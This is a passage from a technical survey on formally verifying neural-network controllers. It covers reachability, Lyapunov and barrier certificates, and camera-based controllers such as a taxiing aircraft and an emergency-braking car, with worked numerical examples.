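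In one test, dividing the starting set into eight pieces reduced the volume of the reachable set by 70%, while the running time rose from about 2 to 5 milliseconds. A larger test involved six quadrotors connected by simulated springs, with 72 state variables in total. DiffReach took 0.2 seconds to enclose two seconds of their motion. In the position coordinates, the enclosure was on average 1.37 times as wide as a set built from 100,000 sampled trajectories. The sampled set lies inside the true one, so the real overestimate is probably smaller.

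A robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder to enclose tightly. The enclosure of its hand position was almost twice as wide as the sampled set, and dividing the starting set into 512 pieces reduced the width by only 13% in one direction and 27% in the other. The number of variables therefore doesn't reliably predict how tight the result will be.

Shen and Chou also trained networks with and without a penalty on the size of the reachable set, for a quadrotor and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. The penalty made the sets much smaller and reduced prediction or tracking performance only slightly. This provides some of the missing evidence on how much certified training reduces performance in control, though it covers only two tasks. In the block task, the planner uses a learned model of how the block moves, so the guarantee applies to that model, and the real block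 may move differently.

Long time horizons remain a problem. When Shen and Chou followed the quadrotor and its controller for five times as long as in their main test, 42% of the enclosures became infinitely large. Splitting the starting ranges of the three rotation angles reduced this to 24%. The finite enclosures still had a median volume about six times that of the sampled set.

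## Proofs that hold for all time

A reachability proof covers only a fixed length of time. The proofs for the navigation robot in the 2026 competition cover six seconds, so they don't rule out a crash in the seventh. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) points out that the safety of a cruise-control system can't depend on the length of the trip. Control engineers have an older kind of proof without this limit. It examines one step from every state in a region, rather than following trajectories, and shows that some quantity always changes in the right direction. Because this holds for every step, the proof covers any number of steps.

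### Staying safe and settling down

A set of states is forward invariant if the closed-loop system never leaves it once inside. If such a set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system stays safe for all time.

A barrier function B describes such a set by its sign. It is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and the machine never moves from a state where B is at least zero to one where it is negative. The formula for the car approaching a wall, from the previous section, is a barrier function:

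B = p − v²/8

Here p is the distance to the wall in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. Under full braking on the worst slope, the speed falls by 4 metres per second every second. Both p and v²/8 then shrink at v metres per second, so B stays constant. On a gentler slope, B rises. This proves that a controller that brakes fully whenever B reaches zero never hits the wall, but not that the car makes any progress.

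A Lyapunov function V proves convergence. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Proofs for digital controllers often require V to fall by at least a fixed share κ at every step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(present state)

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to its target. If the set of states where V is below some threshold c lies inside the region checked, and the condition holds throughout that set, then the set is forward invariant and is part of the region of attraction. The threshold matters because some trajectories can leave a region even if V falls throughout it.

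These proofs avoid the errors that accumulate in reachability analysis, because the verifier only has to bound one step. But someone has to find V or B first.

### A controller with a limited command

The unstable plant from the section on robust control, x(k+1) = 1.1·x(k) + u(k), shows how such a proof works when the motor has limited strength. Suppose the controller's command is −0.6·tanh(x), which never exceeds 0.6 in size:

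x(k+1) = 1.1·x(k) − 0.6·tanh(x(k))

The next state always has the same sign as x, so V = x² falls exactly when the command's size, 0.6·tanh|x|, is greater than the plant's growth, 0.1·|x|. This is true for every |x| up to almost exactly 6, except at the target, x = 0.

| x | Next x | V | Next V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 2.70 | 9 | 7.31 |
| 5.9 | 5.89 | 34.81 | 34.69 |
| 6.1 | 6.11 | 37.21 | 37.33 |
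| 8 | 8.20 | 64 | 67.24 |

Every starting state with V below 35, which means |x| below about 5.92, therefore converges to zero. A state that starts at 6.1 grows without limit because the motor is too weak to bring it back.

Near the edge of the certified region, V falls by only 0.3% per step. Requiring V to fall by at least 10% per step shrinks the region to |x| below 3.96, but it also limits how long convergence can take. For example, a state with V = 15 then reaches V = 0.01 within 70 steps.

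A bounded disturbance, such as a gust that shifts the state by at most 0.1 at every step, changes both ends of the region. The command has to outweigh both the growth and the gust, which it does only when |x| is between about 0.2 and 5. States inside this range approach the target until they are within about 0.2 of it, and then stay there. If |x| starts above about 5, a steady gust can drive the state away permanently. If gusts can exceed about 0.4, no such range exists.

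A verifier can treat an uncertain plant parameter as an additional input, as it does a disturbance. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function that both depend on the plant's parameters, and searches for violations over all combinations of state and parameter in a given range.

A loop has a related property, contraction, if any two of its trajectories move closer together. Contraction doesn't depend on the distance to a target, so it is useful when a robot has to follow a changing path. In the example, the distance between neighbouring states shrinks only where |x| is below 1.54. States 4 and 5 move to 3.80 and 4.90, so both approach zero while the gap widens from 1 to 1.10. With ordinary distance, the contraction proof covers about a quarter of the range that the Lyapunov proof does, but other ways of measuring distance could cover more.

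### Checking the condition on a box

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work on boxes, but the set where V is below its threshold usually has a curved boundary that depends on V itself. In the example, a verifier might receive the box from −10 to 10. If the specification requires V to fall throughout the box, the check fails at x = 8, even though that state is outside the certified region.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, solve this problem with an "or" condition of the kind described earlier. For every state in the box, one of two statements must hold:

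- V falls by the required share and the next state is still in the box.
- V is at least the threshold, here 35.

A verifier can check the positive half of the example in pieces, except for a small interval around zero. V falls for states up to 5.95. Between 5.95 and 6, V is above 35, and between 6 and 10 it is at least 36, so the second statement holds. The two statements overlap between 5.92 and 6, which gives the verifier room to place a cut. With a threshold of 35.999, the overlap would almost vanish and the verifier would need much smaller pieces.

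Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box and then certified the largest set {V < c} that fitted inside it. This could leave out part of the box even when V fell everywhere in it. Yang and colleagues give an example with two state variables in which every state in a square moves a tenth of the way to the centre at each step. With V = x² + y², the earlier methods certify only the largest circle inside the square, or 79% of the square's area. The new condition certifies the whole square, because no state leaves it.

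For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, Yang and colleagues could always find violations during training under the old condition, and they obtained a verified controller only after switching to the new one.

### Learning the controller and the proof together

A Lyapunov function must suit its controller, so researchers usually train both at once, as two neural networks. The procedure alternates between training and searching:

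1. Propose a controller and a function V.
2. Search for a state where the condition fails.
3. Add this state to the training data, and retrain both networks to remove the violation.
4. When the search finds no more violations, ask a sound verifier for a proof. If it fails, continue training.

Suppose the first proposal for the saturating example is the weaker command −0.3·tanh(x), and the designer wants convergence from every |x| up to 5. The search finds a violation at x = 4, where the state moves to 4.1 and V rises from 16 to 16.8. Further training can strengthen the command, and a factor of 0.6 removes the violation.

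*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) used the solver dReal both to search for violations and to prove that there were none. dReal either proves that no state violates the condition or returns a state that violates a slightly loosened version of it. That state may satisfy the original condition, but adding it to the training data does no harm. The controllers were almost always linear, and training started from a standard linear design. For an inverted pendulum, dReal confirmed that V decreases throughout a disc of radius 6 around the target, except in a small region at the centre. Checking a two-link robot, which has four state variables instead of two, took about 760 times as long.

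*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) used neural networks for both the controller and the Lyapunov function, with a solver that either proves the condition or returns a counterexample. Yang and colleagues then replaced the solver during training with a fast gradient-based attack, and ran α,β-CROWN only afterwards. They also guaranteed part of the proof by construction:

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

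Here φ is a neural network, x* is the target, R is a learned matrix, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. The last term is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever values training produces, so the only condition left to check is that V decreases over time. The networks were small, with at most four hidden layers of up to 16 units each.

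In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train on boxes of states instead of single states. Their loss penalises the proven bound on the violation in each box, as in certified training for images, and they split any box that can't yet be proven. For the planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million during training, and by the end simple bounds were enough to prove 95.6% of them. The verifier can then start from these boxes instead of dividing the region from scratch.

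*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trains without a fixed box. The method uses a theorem by Zubov that describes the whole region of attraction exactly. Zubov's function takes a starting state, sums the distance from the target over the entire future trajectory, and compresses the total to a number between 0 and 1. Under suitable conditions, the result is below 1 where the trajectory converges and equal to 1 where it doesn't. Training pushes V towards this function, using states from both sides of the current boundary, and enlarges the box to include the farthest points on converging trajectories. The search for counterexamples starts only after this stage.

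The table gives the volume of each certified region and how long the final verification took. The volumes for Yang and colleagues come from the comparison by Shi and colleagues. Volumes are comparable only within a row, because each plant has different state variables.

| Plant | State variables | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239; 33 s | 505; 1.8 s | 2,947; 3.6 s |
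| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 187; 25 s | 458; 2.2 s | 1,169; 3.9 s |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 18; 39 s | 21; 3.0 s | 122; 3.8 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | – | 1.35; 2.7 s | 306; 21 hours |
| Planar take-off and landing | 6 | – | 47; 16 s | 19,100; attack only |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 3.3; 1.1 hours | 54; 49 s | 6.6 million; attack only |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹; 8.9 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶; 0.8 hours | – |
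| Quadrotor, three dimensions | 12 | – | – | 1.2 billion; simulation only |

"Attack only" means a strong attack found no violation, and "simulation only" means the evidence is sampled trajectories. Neither is a proof, so the largest volumes in the last column aren't certified regions. For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues did prove that one smaller set is forward invariant. The proof took 58 hours and guarantees that the quadrotor never leaves the set, but not that it settles at its target.

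The columns aren't fully comparable, because Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues treat time as a series of steps, while Li and colleagues treat it as continuous. A continuous-time proof has to bound the product of V's gradient and the plant's motion, which is hard to do tightly. This probably explains part of the jump from 2.7 seconds to 21 hours for the cart and pole. Li and colleagues' region is also far larger, but Shi and colleagues confined this plant to a box with a volume of 16, so no method restricted to that box could certify 306.

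On the six test cases with two state variables, Li and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN was between 30 and 10,000 times as fast as dReal. In the case with the widest gap, dReal took nearly 11 hours and α,β-CROWN took 4 seconds. The comparison comes from people who develop α,β-CROWN.

Dimension still strongly affects the amount of verification work. After training, the verifier used by Shi and colleagues examined about 18,000 boxes for the cart and pole, 154 million for the planar quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the quadrotor with lidar. The lidar problem has eight variables because the controller has no access to the true state. A third network estimates four state variables from the lidar readings, and the proof must include the error in each estimate. Yang and colleagues allow the initial estimate to be wrong but assume no sensor noise afterwards.

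Verification of neural barrier functions has also moved from general solvers to bound propagation. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds the network, the plant and the available commands with linear functions. It reports that this method outperforms solver-based tools and works on much larger networks. The method proves that a set is forward invariant, and the paper leaves other requirements, such as reaching a target, to future work.

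### How large a region needs to be

A verified Lyapunov condition means little without the size of the region, because a condition verified only on a tiny region can be useless. If the threshold is zero, every controller passes the check, since the clause "or V is at least the threshold" is always true. Shi and colleagues note that training can satisfy the condition trivially by making V large almost everywhere, so they add a loss term that rewards a larger region.

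Volume can be a misleading measure, though. The lidar quadrotor's certified region fills only about 0.1% of the eight-dimensional box that Shi and colleagues searched, but a copy of the box shrunk to the region's volume would still be 43% as wide in every direction. Similarly, the region has 164 times the volume of the one that Yang and colleagues certified, but this corresponds to only 1.9 times the width.

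Whether such a region is useful depends on the disturbances. The lidar quadrotor's box extends only 10 centimetres above and below the target height, and the certified region lies inside it. A gust that moves the quadrotor further than that voids the guarantee, even if the controller would recover. In the saturating example, a certified region of |x| below 0.05 would be useless against gusts of 0.1, because a single gust could push the state out. An engineer needs to compare the region's width in each direction with the disturbances and starting errors the machine will meet.

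### The hole around the target

V stops falling at the target, so most of these proofs exclude a small neighbourhood around it or allow a small tolerance.

Chang and colleagues excluded a ball of radius 0.2 for the pendulum and 0.1 for their other plants. They argue that deviations this small are physically insignificant. This argument is less convincing for the two-link robot, whose whole verified domain has a radius of only 0.5. They also relaxed the conditions slightly for this robot and for a landing aircraft to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

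Li and colleagues choose the hole more carefully, as a set of the form {V ≤ c₁}, and verify that V falls everywhere between c₁ and a larger threshold c₂. A continuous-time trajectory can't jump across this band, so every trajectory that starts below c₂ enters the hole and stays there, though the proof doesn't show where in the hole it ends up. In their examples, the hole occupied less than 0.1% of the certified region. During verification, the tool can raise c₁ or lower c₂ to exclude a counterexample near either edge of the band. The boxes it has already proved remain valid because the new condition covers fewer states.

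The tutorial on α,β-CROWN by Li and colleagues uses a small tolerance instead. In its sample code, V must fall by 10% per step, to within 0.000001. Such a proof guarantees only that V eventually falls to about 0.00001. If V is the squared distance from the target, the system is guaranteed only to get within about 0.003 of it.

Mistakes near the target can undermine the whole proof. Li and colleagues report that the published code for Chang's path-following example forces the steering command to zero at the target. The car has to keep its wheels turned to stay on its circular path, so the claimed convergence to the target fails. The excluded ball may have hidden the error from the solver. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in another published method, whose controller for a simple moving mass applied 37% of its maximum force at the target, where it should have applied none. Yang and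 colleagues prevent this by subtracting the network's output at the target and adding the correct command.

A bug in the exclusion can also make the hole far too large. Yang and colleagues examined the code of a 2023 method by Junlin Wu and others, which was supposed to skip the states where all six variables were below 0.1 in size. The code instead skipped every state where any one variable was below 0.1. If each variable ranges from −1 to 1, the intended hole is a millionth of the volume, but the actual hole was 47%. Wu and colleagues fixed the bug, but Yang and colleagues couldn't get training to succeed for that plant with the corrected code.

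### When no certificate turns up

Failure to find a certificate doesn't show that the machine is unstable. Consider a plant with two state variables:

x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + 2·y(k)

y(k+1) = 0.5·y(k)

The system converges from every starting state, but V = x² + y² isn't a Lyapunov function for it. In one step from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), V rises from 1 to 4.25. The function V = x² + 16y² does work, because it falls everywhere except at the target. The state (0, 1) is therefore a counterexample to the first V, but it doesn't show that any trajectory fails to converge.

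Chang and colleagues cite simple plants that converge from every starting state but have no polynomial Lyapunov function, which is one argument for using neural networks. Even when a network can represent a valid Lyapunov function, training may fail to find it, and a verifier may run out of time before confirming a correct one.

For example, Li and colleagues simulated more than a million trajectories of the quadrotor with 12 state variables, starting from their estimated region, and all of them converged. If the trajectories were a fair sample, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about three in a million starting states fail to converge. A longer attack still often found states where the Lyapunov condition failed. The controller may well be stable throughout the region, but neither result proves or refutes this. Refuting it would require an actual trajectory that doesn't converge.

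A successful certificate can understate the range of starting states from which a controller stabilizes the system, known as the region of attraction. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) notes that the Lyapunov conditions may hold in only part of this region. In an example from *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a neural controller holds an iron ball at a set height. dReal verified the conditions, and a numerical calculation then suggested that the region of attraction was larger than the guaranteed one.

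### Reusing a proof made by hand

For some machines, control engineers have already proved by hand which commands are safe. Teuber and colleagues reuse such proofs in a method called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that gives the permitted commands in every state. A neural network can then choose among these commands to improve comfort or save energy.

In their cruise-control example, the car ahead drives at constant speed. Full braking is always permitted, and other accelerations only under certain conditions. In a simplified version, let p be the gap and v the speed at which it closes. If the brakes can slow the car by 4 metres per second squared, the car is safe as long as p is at least v²/8, the same barrier function as for the wall. An acceleration is permitted if this condition will still hold at the next decision, half a second later.

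Suppose the gap closes at 20 metres per second, so the car needs 50 metres to avoid a collision. If the gap is 62 metres, the car may keep its speed, because 52 metres will remain. If the gap is 58 metres, keeping its speed would leave only 48 metres, so it must brake. Full braking leaves 48.5 metres and lowers the closing speed to 18 metres per second, at which the car needs only 40.5 metres.

VerSAILLE combines the two kinds of proof as follows:

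1. Prove that every controller that keeps to the envelope is safe forever. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine programs with physical motion, and a computer checks it.
2. Translate the envelope automatically into a formula that relates the state to the new command.
3. Verify that the network's command satisfies this formula in every state of the forward invariant set.

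Step 3 checks only the network, because step 1 already accounts for the plant's motion. The hand-made proof in effect supplies the network's specification. Teuber and colleagues prove that if a network passes step 3, the guarantee holds for unlimited time.

The formula typically contains products such as v², which most network verifiers don't accept. A second tool, Mosaic, replaces the nonlinear constraints with linear ones, passes the simpler problems to an existing verifier, and checks any counterexamples against the original formula. On a vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, Teuber and colleagues proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and listed all the regions with counterexamples in others. They report that closed-loop reachability tools couldn't give such guarantees because of their approximation errors.

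This approach avoids the search for a Lyapunov or barrier function only where someone has already proved an envelope safe. The guarantee also depends on the assumptions of that proof, such as the car ahead keeping a constant speed. A network can fail step 3 and still be safe, because an envelope that is easy to prove may forbid harmless commands. For example, a rule based on braking at 4 metres per second squared rejects some commands that would be safe in a car that can brake at 8.

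## When the controller sees through a camera

A small Cessna taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second, steered by a neural network that receives pictures from a camera on the right wing. Two numbers describe the aircraft's state: its sideways distance p from the centreline in metres, and its heading error θ, the angle between its heading and the runway. The runway's edges are 10 metres from the centreline, so "stay on the runway" is easy to specify:

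always |p| < 10

The plant is simple too. With a steering angle φ and a time step of h seconds,

p(k+1) = p(k) + 5h·sin θ(k)

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + h·tan φ(k)

The network estimates p and θ from the picture, and a fixed rule turns the estimates p̂ and θ̂ into a steering angle φ. With angles in degrees, the rule is φ = −0.74·p̂ − 0.44·θ̂.

This example comes from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021). The network's input is a greyscale picture of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. To bound the steering angle for a range of states, a verifier needs the set of pictures that the camera could take from those states, and nobody has a formula for this set. Even at one fixed p and θ, the picture depends on the light, skid marks, and whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The usual substitute, an ℓp ball around a picture,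 covers pixel noise but not these variations.

To deal with the missing map from states to images, researchers have trained a network to generate the images, calculated them from geometry, or left them out and assumed a limit on the error in the estimated state.

### Generating the pictures

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network generates pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Katz and colleagues trained a generator with four inputs: p, θ and two latent variables, which have no fixed meaning but account for differences between pictures taken from the same state. They then proceeded as follows:

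1. Train the generator on 10,000 pictures of one 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator.
2. Train a smaller ReLU network to imitate the generator, because most verifiers at the time accepted only simple networks.
3. Connect this network's output to the controller's input. The joint network has four inputs instead of 128.
4. Divide the state space into 16,384 cells, and bound the steering angle for every state in each cell and every allowed value of the latent variables.
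5. Use the plant's equations to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next, and repeat.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting sideways position if its heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive when the aircraft was near an edge and pointed outwards. This is partly unavoidable, since an aircraft 20 centimetres from the edge and heading 10 degrees outwards crosses it in about a quarter of a second. They also proved that the aircraft reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof allows the latent variables to change freely at every step, so it covers even a runway whose markings change from moment to moment.

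The proof covers only pictures the generator can produce. To measure how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training picture to the nearest generated one. This exposed a flaw in another small generator they had trained. That generator seemed to produce only views between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof based on it would not have covered the dashes. For the generator they used, the worst match differed from the training picture by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

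A good score on this test doesn't show that the generator covers real pictures, because the training pictures come from a simulator and show a single stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. Even the training pictures usually differ slightly from the nearest generated ones, so strictly speaking, the proof doesn't cover them either.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) made the analysis of such systems tighter by putting the generator, controller and plant into one calculation and analysing several time steps at once. This preserves the link between state and command, as in the calculations for controllers without a camera. For the taxiing aircraft, the older method's analysis settled on a region 175% larger than the new method's.

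### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder benchmark, in which a car must stop before it reaches an obstacle. The car starts up to 60 metres away, travelling at up to 30 metres per second. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image. A second network chooses how hard to brake 20 times a second, using this estimate and the car's true speed.

The table divides this benchmark's starting states into 10,000 cells. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, completely settled the greyscale version. They first searched for collisions, then followed the car forwards from its starting states. Where this was inconclusive, they also worked backwards from the collisions. The backward analysis accounted for more than half of the cells they proved safe.

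| Source of pictures | Verification by | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The number of collisions overstates the controller's failures, because no controller could avoid a collision in most of the cells where one occurs. Under full braking, the car decelerates at 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. In just under a third of the starting states, the car is too close to the obstacle to stop in time.

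The world model in the last row is a new kind of generator whose latent variables are physical quantities with stated ranges, so a proof covers a known range of conditions, such as lighting. In a GAN, a range of latent values doesn't correspond to any clear set of conditions. In the world model, the state determines the layout of the picture, and the latent variables rescale and shift whole layers of it. They can brighten a scene or make a pattern fade, but they can't add an object to the road.

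The world models also match the simulator's pictures better than the GANs do. On a structural similarity measure where 1 means identical, the colour world model scored 0.82 on held-out pictures, compared with 0.49 for a GAN with 130 times as many parameters and 0.45 for the greyscale GAN. The one complete result in the table is therefore for pictures that resemble the simulator's rather poorly. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects either kind of generator to a real camera.

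The choice of perception network also affects how much can be proved. For the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original perception network, which uses attention, with a smaller convolutional one. In a separate test with 10 GPU-hours for each network, they proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with the original. But the original network's average distance error was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 for the smaller one. An engineer may have to choose between the more accurate network and the one that is easier to verify.

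### Calculating the pictures from geometry

An engineer who knows exactly how a scene is drawn doesn't need to learn the map from state to image. Estornell and colleagues divide the scene into objects and describe how each one moves in the image as the state changes. Their most complex example, Acrobot, is an arm with two links. The first link rotates about a fixed point, and the second rotates about the end of the first.

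Suppose a pixel has brightness 1 when it shows only the background and 0.2 when the arm covers it completely. If the arm covers a share α of the pixel, its brightness is 1 − 0.8·α. As the arm turns from 40 to 45 degrees, α might rise from 0 to 1 and stay within 0.1 of (angle − 40)/5. The brightness then stays within 0.08 of 1 − 0.16·(angle − 40).

Such a bound preserves how the pixel's value depends on the angle. If each pixel had only a fixed range, from 0.2 to 1, the verifier would also have to account for pictures in which the arm is missing or appears in two places at once. Estornell and colleagues calculate linear bounds for every object, combine them into bounds for the whole picture, and pass these through the controller and the plant.

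They tested the method on a pendulum, a rod balanced on a cart, and Acrobot, using colour pictures of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At the largest size, bounding the pictures for one time step took about 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot. The reachable sets were useful for several steps but became looser over time, especially for Acrobot's second link. Larger pictures tended to give looser bounds, although this may be partly because each picture size had its own controller.

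Unlike a proof based on a learned generator, this one covers every picture the scene can produce, if the geometric description is exact. An exact description is realistic for a simulator that draws simple shapes on a fixed background, but a real runway has shadows, worn paint and reflections, and the aircraft's camera blurs the picture. The tests also moved objects in front of a fixed camera, whereas the taxiing aircraft's movement changes the perspective of the whole scene. Estornell and colleagues mention an earlier tool for aircraft landing, NNLander-VeriF, that derives image constraints from a range of camera positions but handles only one kind of transformation.

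### Bounding the perception error

The remaining approach is to assume a limit on how far the estimated state can be from the true state, and then prove that the controller tolerates every error within that limit. This doesn't require a model of the camera images.

Steady estimation errors shift the taxiing aircraft off the centreline by an amount that is easy to calculate. The aircraft settles parallel to the runway when the steering angle is zero, which requires 0.74·p̂ + 0.44·θ̂ = 0. If the estimate of p is always one metre too high, the aircraft settles one metre from the centreline. If the estimate of θ is always one degree too high, it settles about 0.6 metres away. Increasing the factor of 0.44 without increasing the 0.74 would make the offset from the heading error larger.

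Lin and colleagues let the errors change at every moment in the most harmful way, and use Hamilton–Jacobi analysis to calculate whether the aircraft can leave the runway. The steering rule is simple enough for them to find the worst errors without bounding the rule's output first. The aircraft starts on the centreline and taxis for 20 seconds.

Lin and colleagues ran the perception network on test pictures from the flight simulator and chose the error limits to cover a given share of the errors they observed. With limits that covered 99.68% of them, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway. With limits that covered 99.7%, the worst errors could drive it off, so limits that cover every observed error are also too large for this controller. With different factors in the steering rule, the aircraft stayed safe at 99.7%.

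The steady-error calculation may explain why the last few pictures matter so much. Only very large errors, such as 4 metres in position and 10 degrees in heading together, push the aircraft 10 metres off the centreline. The network's errors are probably far smaller than this on most pictures, but it is badly wrong on a few.

The 99.68% figure is only a share of the test results, with no confidence level, and doesn't guarantee anything about new pictures. Even if each new picture independently had a 0.32% chance of an error outside the limits, a run with one picture per second would have about a 6% chance of at least one such error, and a run with 20 pictures per second about a 72% chance. After such an error the proof no longer applies, though the aircraft may still stay on the runway.

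Engineers can use statistics to calculate the missing confidence level. If 32 of 10,000 independent test pictures fell outside the limits, for example, an engineer could be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.43%. But this assumes that the test pictures are a fair sample of what the camera will record. The result doesn't cover conditions missing from the test, such as snow or a dirty lens. Consecutive pictures are also not independent, because a shadow that causes an error in one picture will probably cause an error in the next.

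*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) replaces the statistical assumption with one about smoothness. If the error is small on the training data and can't change abruptly around them, it stays within a known limit there. Suppose the position error is 0.2 metres at one training state and changes by at most 0.1 metres for every metre the aircraft moves. Two metres away, the error is at most 0.4 metres. This result is only as reliable as the figure of 0.1, which depends on both the network and how the scene's appearance changes.

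Barrier functions can also include a limit on the estimation error. Lin and colleagues note that such a barrier function may not exist when the limit is too large.

### Specifying keypoints together

Verifying the perception network itself could bound the estimation error without relying on test results. Luo and Liu verify a network that locates 23 keypoints, such as points on the wings and tail, in a photograph of a parked aeroplane. A separate algorithm uses the keypoints to calculate the aeroplane's position and orientation relative to the camera.

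The user cares about errors in the aeroplane's position and orientation, so the requirement starts with limits on those. The loosest version allows rotation errors of up to 10 degrees about each axis, and position errors of up to 4, 4 and 20 metres along the three axes. Luo and Liu translate these limits into linear inequalities on the keypoint errors. The translation is approximate, so a proof about the keypoints doesn't strictly prove that the position and orientation errors stay within their limits.

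An earlier method checks each keypoint separately, which is too strict. Suppose the errors of two keypoints must add up to between −4 and 4 pixels. A separate check has to limit each error to something like 2 pixels, so it rejects errors of 3 and −3, which a joint check accepts because they cancel.

For each keypoint, the network produces a map that scores every location in the picture, and it selects the location with the highest score. Luo and Liu first compute a set that contains every map the network could produce for a given set of pictures. A mixed-integer program then searches this set for maps whose highest scores lie at a forbidden combination of locations. If there are none, the requirement holds. Otherwise the result is undecided, because the set may also contain maps that the network cannot produce.

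Each picture set consists of blends of a photograph and copies of it with people or vehicles pasted in. The table gives results for sets made with four copies. The "Tests" column gives the share of sets for which 100 random blends all met the requirement, and the other columns give the share of sets proved to meet it.

| Allowed errors | Beside aeroplane: tests | Joint | Separate | Over aeroplane: tests | Joint | Separate |
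|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 100% | 97% | 53% | 100% | 52% | 31% |
| 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 100% | 98% | 0% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 99% | 62% | 0% | about 90% | 21% | 0% |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 91% | 7% | 0% | 68% | 2% | 0% |

The joint check clearly proves more than the separate check, but it becomes much less effective at the accuracy a nearby vehicle might need. Luo and Liu attribute the gap between tests and proofs to the loose enclosure. The network itself met the strictest requirement on only 97 of the 200 original photographs. When objects covered part of the aeroplane, the joint check took about four minutes on average at the loosest setting, and the separate check took about one.

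These proofs could in principle supply the error limits that a closed-loop analysis needs, but so far they apply only to blends of particular photographs. Blending a picture that includes a person with one that doesn't produces an unrealistic image of a half-transparent person. The brightness tests changed pixel values by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, much less than a passing cloud would.

### Do ℓp certificates help the closed loop?

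They help against small changes to the pixels, but only in combination with a limit on the network's ordinary errors. The total error in the estimated position satisfies

total error ≤ error on the unaltered picture + largest change within the ball

An ℓp certificate for the perception network can limit only how far an attacker shifts the network's estimate. If the network is wrong by up to 2 metres on unaltered pictures and an attacker can shift its estimate by another 0.3 metres, the controller has to tolerate an error of 2.3 metres. If the error on unaltered pictures is unknown, the certificate doesn't show whether the aircraft stays on the runway.

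Limiting the second term matters when someone could tamper with the images. Katz and colleagues cite an earlier study that found sequences of pixel noise that made the taxiing network steer the aircraft off the runway. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) calls certificates for predictions alone "inherently limited" and combines them with robust control to obtain guarantees for the whole control loop.

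An ℓp ball is much less useful for ordinary changes in the view. Estornell and colleagues point out that a ball large enough to cover even a slight change in camera angle would be too loose to prove anything.

ℓp certificates might also help to close the gap between generated and real pictures. If every real picture lay within some distance of a generated picture for the same state, and the verifier allowed for all changes up to that distance, the proof would cover the real pictures too. The figures from Akinwande and colleagues give an idea of the distances involved. For the taxiing aircraft, the typical error of the small GAN is 0.041 per pixel, which adds up to a Euclidean distance of about 0.46 over 128 pixels. For the colour driving pictures, even the better world model has a typical error of 0.118 per value, or about 6.5 over 3,072 values. Cohen and colleagues, by comparison, could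 certify only about half of their test photographs at a radius of 0.5. The idea is therefore more plausible for the tiny runway pictures than for the road, and in both cases a proof would need the largest distance, not a typical one.

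## What the proof assumes and how industry covers the rest

The gap between generated and real pictures is one example of a wider problem. A closed-loop certificate is a proof about equations, and it applies to a real machine only if the plant equations are accurate, the disturbances stay within their assumed limits, every command arrives on time, the onboard computer's arithmetic matches the proof's, and the verifier has no bugs. Engineers cover some of these gaps by extending the proof, and others with backup systems, tests and certification rules.

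### The plant equations

A factor of 11 is enough for the controller to hold up the pendulum's one-metre rod because it exceeds gravity divided by the rod's length, which is about 10. If the real rod is 90 centimetres long, that ratio is 11.1 and the rod falls. The proof is still correct, but it covers only the one-metre rod.

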